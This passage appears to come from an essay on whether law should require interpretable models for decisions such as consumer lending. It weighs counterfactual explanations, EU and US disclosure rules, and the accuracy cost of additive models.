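The case for interpretable models is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly true even of a neural network. The Court of Justice has suggested that such explanations may be enough, so a lender in Europe might meet its duty to explain without an interpretable model. In the United States, Regulation B would still require a lender to identify the principal reasons for its decision, which is harder to do accurately for a neural network.

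Babic and Cohen admit that their proposed legal requirement for interpretability would sometimes force people to use a less accurate algorithm, because some of the most accurate ones, in medicine and elsewhere, cannot be interpretable. They would rather have lawmakers face the choice between accuracy and interpretability openly than pretend that post-hoc explanations avoid it.

Requiring additive models would reduce accuracy more for some tasks than for others. Judging by Rudin's account of the FICO competition, a requirement limited to consumer lending might reduce it only slightly. A general requirement would reduce it most where predictions depend heavily on interactions, as they did for California house prices.
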